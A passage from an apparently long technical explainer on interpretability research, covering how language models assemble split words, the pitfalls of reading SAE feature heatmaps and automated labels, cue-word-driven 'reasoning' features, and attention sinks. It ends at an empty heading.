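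A similar transfer happens between ordinary words, but the effect is much smaller. When Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention test on phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the test closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

The two groups disagree about what the feed-forward networks do. Kaplan and colleagues describe them as retrieving the word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter argue against retrieval because, when they gradually scaled the feed-forward output up from zero, the result improved smoothly, with no jump at a threshold. This does not rule out retrieval, because they scaled an output that the network had already computed, and a retrieved vector at half strength could also have a partial effect. Kaplan and colleagues themselves describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors. Both accounts place the assembled word at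 its last token, and this location is what matters for heatmaps.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight model families. The number of layers these steps took depended on how the model encodes position. Models such as Llama, which use rotary embeddings to represent the distance between tokens, closed 80% of the gap within one to five layers. Models such as GPT-2, which learn a separate vector for each absolute position, needed five to ten. All these experiments used words that have their own token, so they can't show whether words without one, such as "unhappiness", go through exactly the same process. The repetition experiment is more direct evidence for those words.

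### What happens to the original tokens

If the vector at a word's last token comes to represent the whole word, information about the individual tokens may become harder to find there. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. Each probe was trained to predict, from the vector at one position, the token there, one of the three tokens before it, or the next one.

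The probes' accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word, but not at other tokens. The test covered about 80,000 last tokens from Wikipedia articles, and names such as "Star Wars" showed the same pattern. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern", one of the paper's examples, into n | ort | he | astern. So after a few layers, even the string "astern" may be difficult to read from the vector at the position that a heatmap labels "astern".

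Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure, but the information may not be lost. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B often reproduced every token of a word from the last token's vector alone. The vector may identify the word without containing its separate tokens in a form that a linear probe can detect. Later layers could then work out the spelling from the word's identity.

The researchers turned the effect into an erasure score, which estimates whether the model treats a sequence of tokens as one unit. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the score is

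$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + D_p + \dots + D_q}{2n+1}, \qquad D_t = s(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + s(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2).$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is how much the probe's probability for the correct token at position $t+i$ falls between layer 1 and layer 9, when the probe reads the vector at position $t$. The sign $s(t,i)$ is $+1$ if that token lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it comes before it. A sequence scores highly if all its tokens become hard to identify while the tokens before it remain readable. For "Calgary", split into Cal | g | ary, the shorter sequence g | ary scores lower if information about "Cal" also fades at "g", because this suggests that the unit starts earlier.

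Feucht and colleagues used the score to extract a list of units from 500 Wikipedia articles. The list for Llama-2-7B had about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but it contained under 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, at most 5% of the extracted sequences were multi-token words or names, and the list contained about 0.1% of the articles' multi-token words. The researchers point out that Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary four times as large and that its list contains longer expressions such as "gold medalists". So although erasure is clear on average, the score isn't a reliable test of whether the model has assembled a particular word.

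### Longer words and other languages

Busigin and Pinter split words into as many as six tokens and found that the middle tokens pass on information from the first token, each about one layer later than the one before it. Closing 80% of the gap took two layers for two-token words and six layers for six-token words. When they disrupted all the middle positions of five-token words at once, the similarity at the last token fell by up to 21%. The drop is moderate because the last token can also attend directly to the first.

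Middle positions can also represent parts of the word. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied the repetition method of Kaplan and colleagues to every token of a word instead of only the last. Their main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and they worked with 14 languages. In the name "Layla", split into L | ay | la, they could read "Lay" from the position of "ay" in the first layer and "Layla" from the position of "la" in the fifth. They saw words being assembled gradually like this in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

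An unfinished word that looks like another word could also cause errors in a heatmap. "Lay" is an English verb unrelated to the name "Layla", so a feature for the verb could fire briefly inside the name. Mehta and colleagues did not look at features, but a feature that fires on the middle of a word may be responding to this kind of resemblance.

The effect should be more common in languages that tokenizers split heavily. Mehta and colleagues found that Qwen3's tokenizer uses over four times as many tokens for Hindi text as for the same content in English, and about ten times as many for Odia, although the Odia text has a similar number of characters. More positions in such text fall in the middle of a word, before the model has seen all of it. The word representations also seem less reliable in languages that the model does not officially support. New vocabulary entries that the researchers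 created from these representations worked poorly in those languages, which the researchers attribute to weaker internal activations.

An experiment on Arabic suggests that the assembly of a split word at its last token is not specific to English. Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B new vocabulary entries for whole Arabic words, starting from the vectors at the words' last tokens and then training a small adjustment. The model predicted the new whole-word token correctly 40.2% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the unmodified model predicting the first token of the same words. When the entries started from the average of the words' token vectors instead, accuracy was only 11.7%.

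Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, studied this assembly across languages. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and traced connections between features with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reconstruct the outputs of feed-forward networks. Although the tokenizer had seen equal amounts of each language, it split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53. The Arabic for "the radar", for example, became al-r | ad | ar. The researchers found that the models' early layers, up to layer 3, were occupied with reassembling Arabic words.

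They also measured how directly tokens' input vectors pointed towards the later features needed for an answer. The more a language's words were split, the weaker this link was, with a correlation of −0.82. This would be expected if a word's meaning is absent from its separate tokens and appears only once the model combines them. But the languages also differ in other ways, such as script and grammar, so the correlation doesn't show that splitting alone weakened the link. The main models had at most 177 million parameters, far fewer than the Llama and Qwen models above.

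### When the model fails to assemble a word

A model can fail to assemble a word from its tokens even when the split looks linguistically sensible. Busigin and Pinter compared two ways of splitting "advanced". After ad | vanced, Llama-2-7B's predictions for the next token were nearly the same as after the intact word, and included "technology". After advance | d, which keeps the verb whole and separates the ending, it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

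Across all the words tested, the similarity between the split and intact versions predicted the model's behaviour well. Among the fifth of words with the highest similarity, the most likely next token was the same for both versions 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the fifth with the lowest. The tests artificially split words that the tokenizer would normally leave whole, so these figures don't measure how often assembly fails in ordinary text.

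When assembly fails, a feature for the whole word might not fire at any of its tokens, which would leave the word uncoloured in a heatmap. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the feature has nothing to do with the word's meaning. Busigin and Pinter offer a possible check, a linear probe that predicts whether assembly will succeed from the last token's vector at layer 2 of Llama-2-7B. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task was easier than it would be in practice because they tested only the most and least successful fifths of the words, leaving out the 60% in between.

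### Reading a heatmap of a split word

A feature for "unhappiness" will probably fire on "appiness", the token that completes the word. Someone who reads the coloured text literally might conclude that the feature represents happiness, the opposite of its actual meaning.

The expectation is partly an inference, because the experiments on detokenization tested whole vectors rather than SAE features. But an SAE computes its features from the vector at one position, so it can detect the whole word only at positions where the vector represents that word. Individual neurons behave the same way. According to Feucht and colleagues, the 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues found early-layer neurons that fire on the last tokens of multi-token words and of famous people's names, and later work found neurons that respond to combinations such as Bloom | ington.

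What a feature responds to also depends on its layer. In the first layer or two, a feature that fires on "appiness" may be responding to the string itself. In somewhat later layers, such a feature may be responding to the whole word "unhappiness", and near the end of the network, it may be responding to a prediction about the next word. A heatmap shows the same label in all three cases, so it should at least include the feature's layer.

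When a heatmap shows one value per word, averaging over the tokens is usually a poor choice. Suppose a feature has an activation of 6 on "appiness" and 0 on the other two tokens. The average is 2, a third of the value for a single-token word with the same activation, even though the feature fired just as strongly once the word was complete. Taking the value at the last token avoids this. The maximum gives the same result here, but it could also reflect a response to an unfinished word, as in the "Layla" example. Neither method helps if the model never combined the tokens into a representation of the word.

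### Tracing an activation back to its causes

Even after a split word's tokens are joined, the highlighted word may not be what made a feature fire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "locality bias" in *ADAG* for the assumption that a feature can be understood from the token where it fires. They tested this assumption on individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, choosing 128 at random from each layer. For each neuron, they found the 20 passages with its strongest positive and negative activations in a set of 1,000 web documents, each cut to its first 128 tokens. They then calculated how much each earlier token contributed to those activations, leaving out the BOS token because it absorbs much of the attribution in later layers.

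The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons' activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the contribution came from tokens further back. Few words have more than eight tokens, so grouping tokens into words would not be enough to explain most neurons outside the early layers. The documents were short, so the experiment could not detect any influence from more than 128 tokens away.

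A neuron can also affect predictions at later token positions. For 100 documents, Arora and colleagues identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the model's score for the next token. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction more than half of the time.

Their remedy is to describe each neuron with an attribution profile, which has one part for its causes and one for its effects. If $m$ is the neuron's activation at one position, $x_i$ is the input vector of token $i$, and $y_j$ is the model's raw score for a possible next token $j$, the two parts are

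$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}.$$

The first part, the input attribution, estimates how much of the activation came from each input token. For a feature that fires on "appiness", it could show whether "un" or a word in an earlier sentence contributed. The second part, the output contribution, estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each candidate next token.

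ADAG, the system that Arora and colleagues built on these profiles, groups neurons with similar profiles and labels the groups automatically. One test question was "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", to which the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. ADAG labeled one group of neurons "Dallas Texas" based on their profiles. When the researchers set these neurons to zero, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. This shift supports the label, because the model seemed less able to identify which state the question was about.

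They also applied the method to a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Setting a group of neurons linked to the word "pills" to zero raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, which suggests that the group normally helps the model respond safely. The intervention also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so it did not affect safety alone.

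ADAG calculates the profiles approximately, treating many of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and ignoring how tokens influence where attention is directed. A token that makes a head attend to a particular word, without supplying any of the copied content, may receive too little credit. This is probably a minor problem for joining the pieces of a word. In Llama-2-7B, Busigin and Pinter found that the content copied from the first token accounted for almost all of the effect, while changing the attention pattern made a negligible difference. The problem could matter more for a feature that depends on distant context.

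## Feature labels written from highlighted tokens

An SAE for a single layer can have tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to study individually. Researchers therefore use a language model, the labeller, to read the heatmaps and write a short description of each feature, such as "political leaders". Neuronpedia publishes such labels, and people use them to choose which features to monitor or adjust. Anyone who uses a label without checking the heatmaps relies on the labeller's interpretation of the highlighted tokens.

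### From heatmap to label

Paulo and colleagues released an open-source pipeline for labelling features. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fired, put double angle brackets around the firing tokens, and listed the strength of each activation after the passage. Llama 3.1 70B generated a label from these passages. A language model then used the label to predict whether the feature would fire in other passages, and they scored the label by the accuracy of those predictions.

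Paulo and colleagues' prompt focuses the labeller on individual tokens. They tell it that the brackets contain "special words" and that the numbers show how important each token is. A longer version of the prompt divides the work into stages. The labeller must first "find the special words that are selected in the examples" and look for patterns in them, and only in the second stage consider the surrounding words and the sentence as a whole. The longer version barely changed the scores, so they left it out of their main experiments.

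Both versions allow a label about context, but the brackets suggest that the meaning lies in the marked tokens. Arora and colleagues call this assumption locality bias. For the running example, the labeller would see unh<<appiness>>. A capable model may still recognise the whole word, but only "appiness" is marked as special, so a label such as "happiness" would be an understandable mistake. The short passages add to the problem, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do poorly on features that depend on longer contexts.

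The label also depends on which passages the labeller is given. Given the passages that activated one feature most strongly, the labeller described "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. When Paulo and colleagues sampled passages from the feature's whole range of activation, the label also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. These words share letters but not a meaning, so the feature seems to respond at least partly to a string. The broader label raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93 on one test, although for another feature the wider sample only confused the labeller.

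### What the scores can miss

Two of the pipeline's tests are detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scoring model receives a label and a passage and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, it receives the label and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are correct. A label that describes the right tokens but not the right contexts can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

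Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "is" in certain sentences. Its label described verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive prose. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, where guessing would give about 0.5. The scoring model could recognise a linking verb once it was marked, but linking verbs are so common that the label didn't help it find the passages where the feature fires.

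Of the five tests compared with human ratings, fuzzing had the highest rank correlation, at 0.69 against 0.59 for detection. This is weaker support for fuzzing than it seems, because the human ratings also favoured labels about tokens. The highest rating judges could give was that the label "describes the activation of the tokens".

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) added a test in which a language model writes new texts from the label and the researchers check whether those texts activate the feature. In this test, one feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but had the label "belt", and texts about belts did not reliably activate it. The label still did well on two other tests, which used existing texts, because the passages with strong activations contained the word "belt". The expression is complete only at "belt", which may be why the label names that word.

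They also examined labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that already had simulation scores. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict the neuron's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Selecting the top 10% of neurons by this score barely improved results on the other tests and lowered purity, which measures whether the strongest activations are limited to the concept in the label. A label can therefore score well in simulation and still leave out much of what the neuron responds to.

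### Reasoning features that respond to a few tokens

Researchers sometimes choose a feature's name before looking at its tokens. To find "reasoning features", several groups compared activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text and kept the features that differed most. But words such as "wait", "but" and "let" are more common in written reasoning. This method would keep a feature that fires on "wait" even if the feature had nothing else to do with reasoning.

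Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such features on three main models. They used one collection of mathematics problems and one of general questions as reasoning texts, plus a collection of ordinary text. Counting the different layers, this made 14 configurations. In each, they kept the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text.

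Their first test was token injection. For each feature, they ranked the tokens in the reasoning texts by the feature's average activation on them. They inserted a few of the top tokens, usually three, into ordinary texts of 64 tokens and calculated the effect size

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{injected}} - \bar a_{\text{baseline}}}{s},$$

where $\bar a$ is the feature's highest activation in a text, averaged over 500 texts, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens, such as putting them at the start, replacing random words, or adding sequences of two or three tokens, and kept the largest effect. In the 14 configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features reached an effect of at least 0.2, which Ma and colleagues count as weakly token-driven. Between 23% and 66% reached 0.8, a large effect by the usual convention.

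They also calculated a token concentration score, which requires no altered text. It is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on just 30 tokens, those with the highest average activation. Between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features scored above 0.5, so more than half of their activation came from those few tokens. The two measures can give quite different pictures of the same configuration:

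| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Concentration above 0.5 | Effect of injection at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 30% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | General questions | 78% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | Mathematics | 32% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General questions | 69% | 59% |

In the third row, most features fire on a wide range of tokens, but a few of those tokens are enough to raise their activation. Conversely, a feature for "unhappiness" could have a concentration near 1 because it nearly always fires on "appiness", yet inserting "appiness" alone would probably do little, since only the full sequence un | h | appiness would activate it. High concentration therefore shows that a feature fires on few distinct tokens, but not that those tokens are enough to make it fire.

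The injection results also have limits. Ma and colleagues compared the altered texts with unaltered ones, not with texts that had unrelated tokens inserted, so some of the rise could come from inserting any tokens at all. In the one configuration where they compared methods, putting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of features, but massive activations can also distort features at the start of a text. The effects were weaker in two older Gemma-2 models, where between 43% and 56% of features reached 0.2 and the average effect was below 0.3.

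Ma and colleagues ran a different test on 248 of the features that did not respond to injected tokens. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects. It then wrote ordinary texts meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning texts meant not to. One feature that seemed to track planning also activated on travel advice beginning "To reach the ancient temple ruins, tourists first need to". It did not activate on paraphrases of reasoning that avoided this construction. None of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

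That definition is strict, since a feature must fire on reasoning in any wording and ignore everything that merely resembles it. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that some features could respond to both cue words and reasoning. Their results are strong evidence against labeling a single feature "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning texts, but they don't show that SAEs capture nothing about reasoning.

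### How a word becomes a concept in the label

Suppose a feature fires on the word "wait", and the labeller sees 40 passages in which someone solving a problem writes "wait" and then corrects a mistake. The labels "the word 'wait'" and "reconsidering an earlier step" both fit every passage, and a labeller looking for a common theme may well choose the second. To tell them apart, the labeller would need texts that only one label fits, such as "Please wait outside" for the first and "That gives a negative length, so the last step must be wrong" for the second.

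Scoring may not correct the mistake. If the test uses only the strongest firing passages, they may all come from written reasoning, so "Please wait outside" never appears. Passages where someone reconsiders a step but the feature is silent are hard to find by chance. Most features fire in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random sample of silent passages will rarely include one. Paulo and colleagues similarly point out that random silent passages can't show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in a particular context, because few of them contain the word.

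Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why an SAE might learn the word rather than the concept in the first place. In their simplified model, the vector at a position in reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, which stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. The usual SAE penalty with strength $\lambda$ shrinks the coefficient of every direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller coefficient to zero. The cue pays this cost once, while the rest of the vector pays it in every direction.

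For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, with 100 other directions. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75. The other coefficients are typically around 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.25, so nearly all of them become zero. By Ma and colleagues' theorem, at most about 1.4% of the squared length in those other directions survives on average. This model shows how cue words could be kept while reasoning is mostly lost, if reasoning is spread over many directions. It doesn't show that real models represent reasoning this way.

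### The same sentences in two scripts

Serbian allows a cleaner separation of meaning from tokens because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning, but a tokenizer splits them into mostly different tokens. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in both scripts, along with English and Russian versions and paraphrases that native speakers had checked.

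Karne first recorded which of Gemma-3-27B's SAE features were active at the last token of each sentence. The overlap between two versions of a sentence is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. Averaged over all layers, the overlap was 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts and 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase. It was 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences in those languages. Most of the active features therefore stayed the same when nearly all the tokens changed.

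The labels were less dependable. Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described content, then counted how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence. These are the miss rates for labels written by Claude Sonnet:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
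|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average rate for the two Serbian scripts is 30.1%, about four times the English rate, compared with 1.4 times at layer 16. The ratio between the two scripts' rates also grows with depth, from almost 1 to 1.35. One feature labeled "musical instruments" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about moving a bow, but not on the Cyrillic-script Serbian version.

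The fourfold figure is an upper bound, as Karne points out. The selected features had already fired on the English original, which gives the English paraphrase an advantage. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem because neither script was used to select the features.

In a manual check of 60 misses, the labels fitted the features' strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the concept in the label appeared at least partly in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other cases, the feature had fired on English and Russian sentences that did not contain the concept at all. Many of the misses therefore show that the label was incomplete even for English, rather than that the feature failed to recognise its concept in Serbian.

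Karne's results are good evidence that heavier splitting did not drive the changes in active features between Serbian's two scripts. The same Serbian text takes 2.26 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 1.98 in Latin, while English takes 1.24. Karne tested whether sentences with a larger difference in token count had less feature overlap between the scripts, and found almost no relationship. The correlation was −0.17, so the difference in token count accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. It also had no detectable relationship with the number of active features. When a feature behaves differently on different text, tokenization should therefore not be assumed to be the cause.

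However, the test measures overlap rather than miss rates, so it doesn't directly explain why labelled features miss Cyrillic more often. It also would not detect an effect that is equally strong in every sentence, such as that of replacing nearly all the tokens. Karne read the features only at the end of each sentence, after the model has had time to assemble the words. Features that fire in the middle of a split word could be more sensitive to the tokenizer.

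Karne suggests that the labels fail most on the kinds of text that are rarest in training data. English makes up 40–45% of the pages in a large web archive, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbian online seems to be written more often in Latin script than in Cyrillic. This order fits the miss rates, but Karne didn't directly test whether rarity explains them. The effect of rarity would also be hard to separate from that of tokenization in general, because tokenizers tend to split rare kinds of text more heavily.

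Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found much less overlap when they converted Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and compared the features associated with each version. The overlap was typically below 0.3 and stayed low through all the layers of Llama-3.2-1B. The two results are compatible because Verma and colleagues looked only at features that respond selectively to particular languages, which are the ones most likely to depend on script, while Karne counted every active feature. Machine-romanised text is also less natural than Latin-script Serbian, which people actually write.

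### Features of whole passages

Another response is to stop training SAEs on single tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained them on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from Qwen3.5-9B. They averaged the model's vectors over each chunk,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$ and $L$ is the number of tokens. An SAE then produced one set of feature activations for the whole chunk. In the version they call Mean-Chunk, it had to reconstruct $\mu$ itself. In Cross-Chunk, it had to predict the average vector of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the language model had processed separately. The neighbour is likely to share the topic but not the exact wording, so this should favour features for subject matter. A third version combined both tasks.

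The comparison used two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, trained on the same text with dictionaries of the same size. Both reconstruct each token's vector, and Temporal is also trained to activate similar features on neighbouring tokens.

| Test | Best token-level result | Best chunk-level result |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen features that track a high-level concept | 17.2% (BatchTopK) | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) |
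| Finding another passage from the same document with few shared words | 64.1% (Temporal) | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) |
| Detecting backtracking after removal of cue words | under 5% | 66% (Mean-Chunk) |

The last row is most relevant to the problem that Ma and colleagues found. Backtracking means revising a plan, and Wang and colleagues rewrote passages to remove words such as "wait" while keeping the revision. The token-level features almost never detected backtracking in the rewritten passages. On the original passages, which still had the cue words, Temporal had the best detection rate across the five kinds of reasoning tested. Token-level features probably rely on cue words because these words are useful evidence when they appear.

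Averaging alone doesn't remove surface details, since Mean-Chunk still has to reconstruct the words and formatting that remain in the average. Nearly two thirds of its randomly chosen features failed a test for high-level concepts. For each feature, a language model judged whether at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared an idea that no simple surface pattern could explain.

The drawback of a chunk-level feature is that it has one activation for up to 512 tokens, so no heatmap can show which sentence made it fire. This stops a labeller from fixating on the marked tokens, but also gives it no indication of where to look. Chunk-level features may also miss short remarks. In a chunk of 128 tokens, each position contributes less than 1% of the average, so a feature for a single alarming sentence could stay below the threshold for firing.

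Some of the lost detail is recoverable. Before the SAE applies its threshold, a feature's response depends on the product of its encoder weights $w$ with the average vector, and

$$w \cdot \mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} w \cdot h_t,$$

so a tool could divide the response exactly among the positions. But the resulting display would be another heatmap, with the old difficulty that the vector at a position also contains information from earlier tokens. An input attribution that takes the chunk feature as its output and scores whole sentences would be a better way to find out which part of the passage made the feature fire.

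## Attention sinks and attribution to the first token

In many models, attributing a feature's activation to the input tokens gives the largest score to the first token, whatever that token is. This is usually because the first token is an attention sink, a position that receives much of the attention even though its content is uninformative.

### Why attention has to go somewhere

An attention head turns comparison scores into weights with a function called softmax. If $s_{ij}$ is the score from comparing position $i$ with position $j$, the weight is

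$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Softmax produces positive attention weights that add up to one, so a head can't give every position a weight of zero, even when none of them holds anything relevant. For instance, a head that links verbs to their subjects may have nothing useful to copy at a comma, but it still has to distribute a total weight of one.

Putting that weight on the first position disrupts the vector at the comma less than spreading it evenly, which would add a blend of unrelated words. Every later position can attend to the first one, and if the text always begins with a BOS token, the head always copies the same vector from there. With a weight of 0.90 on BOS, the head's output is $0.90\,c + 0.10\,r$, where $c$ is that constant vector and $r$ is a weighted average of what the head copies from everywhere else. Later layers can learn to allow for a constant,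 and if $c$ is small, the head adds almost nothing.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, describes the sum-to-one rule as a widely discussed explanation for sinks. It reports the same pattern in image models, where the sinks are background patches rather than the first token.

### How common sinks are

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, measured sinks in five models on 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens. They counted a head as sinking on the first position if that position received an average weight above 0.3. Perfectly even attention would give it about 0.07. These are the shares of heads that met the threshold:

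| Model | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98% | 3% |
| Qwen2-7B | tokenizer adds none | 82% |
| Pythia-1B | tokenizer adds none | 73% |

A fixed threshold is easier to reach in short texts, as Kiya and colleagues point out, so the percentages might be lower for long documents.

The BOS token was swapped with the token at position 16 to separate the effect of the token from that of its position. In Llama-2-7B, 76% of heads sank on BOS at position 16, and 92% still sank on the first position. (A head can pass the threshold at both.) In Mistral, 64% of heads sank on BOS and only 17% on the first position. Llama's sinks thus depend on both the position and the token, and Mistral's mostly on the token.

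### How a sink forms

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. At first, the vector at the first position has an ordinary size. Then one or two early feed-forward networks write massive activations into a few of its entries. In Llama-2-7B, this happens in the second layer. The value written to an affected entry $k$ is roughly

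$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the network's normalized input, $s$ is a direction that the affected entries share, and $\lambda_k$ is unusually large. Because of the square, an input twice as closely aligned with $s$ produces a value four times as large. The massive values persist in the residual stream until a late layer writes nearly equal values of the opposite sign. These values also cause trouble for SAEs, in training and in rankings of features.

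Before each attention step, the model normalizes the vector $h$, which has $d$ entries, by its length:

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Suppose $h$ has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1 or −1. After normalization, the large entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.06 in size. Two such vectors with unrelated small entries have a cosine similarity of about 0.996. Normalization therefore gives the attention heads almost the same input for different tokens with massive activations. Sun and colleagues observed similarities close to 1 in Llama-2-7B.

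A head scores each available position by comparing its key vector with the current position's query vector. It computes keys from the normalized vectors, so the first position has nearly the same key in every text. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the first position gets a high score almost regardless of the words in the text. Other heads lack this alignment and distribute their attention according to content.

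The first token can attend only to itself, so attention in the early layers applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which moves its vector towards $s$. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in the first position in seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of items developed massive activations. Periods and newlines can also develop them later in a text, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

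Kiya and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, in texts without a BOS token. In Llama-2-7B, the share of attention heads with a sink on that token rose from under 1% to 84%. The share reached 47% to 74% in three other models, but only 15% in Mistral. Changing the positional encoding of the first token's key did not substantially weaken the sink in any model.

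They suggest that the decisive condition is that the token receives only its own content. A text that repeats a single token meets this condition without forced attention, because every position supplies the same content. In Llama-3.2-3B, such texts produced massive activations at every position. Inserting a different token early in the text confined the massive activations to the positions before it. This pattern was consistent in three of the five models and weaker in Mistral and Pythia.

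### Where the accounts differ

The exact trigger inside the feed-forward network is in dispute. The formula above assumes that the network's activation function leaves its inputs almost unchanged for these tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They trace the effect to a single entry of the network's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, entry 894 had a value of 8.8 at the first token of an example text, while every other entry was below 2 in absolute value.

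They then fed the network random numbers. It produced massive activations when they moved the largest number to entry 894, but not when they moved it to entry 0 or 1742. They also proved that as the value $x$ of any one entry grows, the output approaches $x^2 y^*$, where $y^*$ is a fixed vector determined by the network's weights. For entry 894, this vector has the shape of a massive activation.

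Both accounts therefore involve a square, and a direction $s$ that lay almost entirely along one entry would be consistent with both. They differ on whether the trigger is that narrow and whether the activation function can be ignored.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute the first token's massive activations partly to the normalization step just before the feed-forward network. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, that step's learned scaling factors amplify the first token far more than the others. They also report that massive activations emerge in a single layer in every model they studied, whereas Sun and colleagues found two such layers in Qwen2.5-7B.

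The more important question for attribution is whether sinks depend on massive activations at all. Mao and colleagues note that researchers usually regard massive activations as the cause of sinks. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, making one change at a time. The table below includes perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for which lower is better.

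| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Squashing each entry separately instead of normalizing | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training only on predictions beyond position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third models have many sinks despite much smaller activations, while the last has few sinks despite activations ten times the usual size. Large activations and sinks normally occur together in today's models, but neither guarantees the other. A tool that checks only for extreme values could therefore miss sinks in a model with a different design.

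### What a score on BOS means

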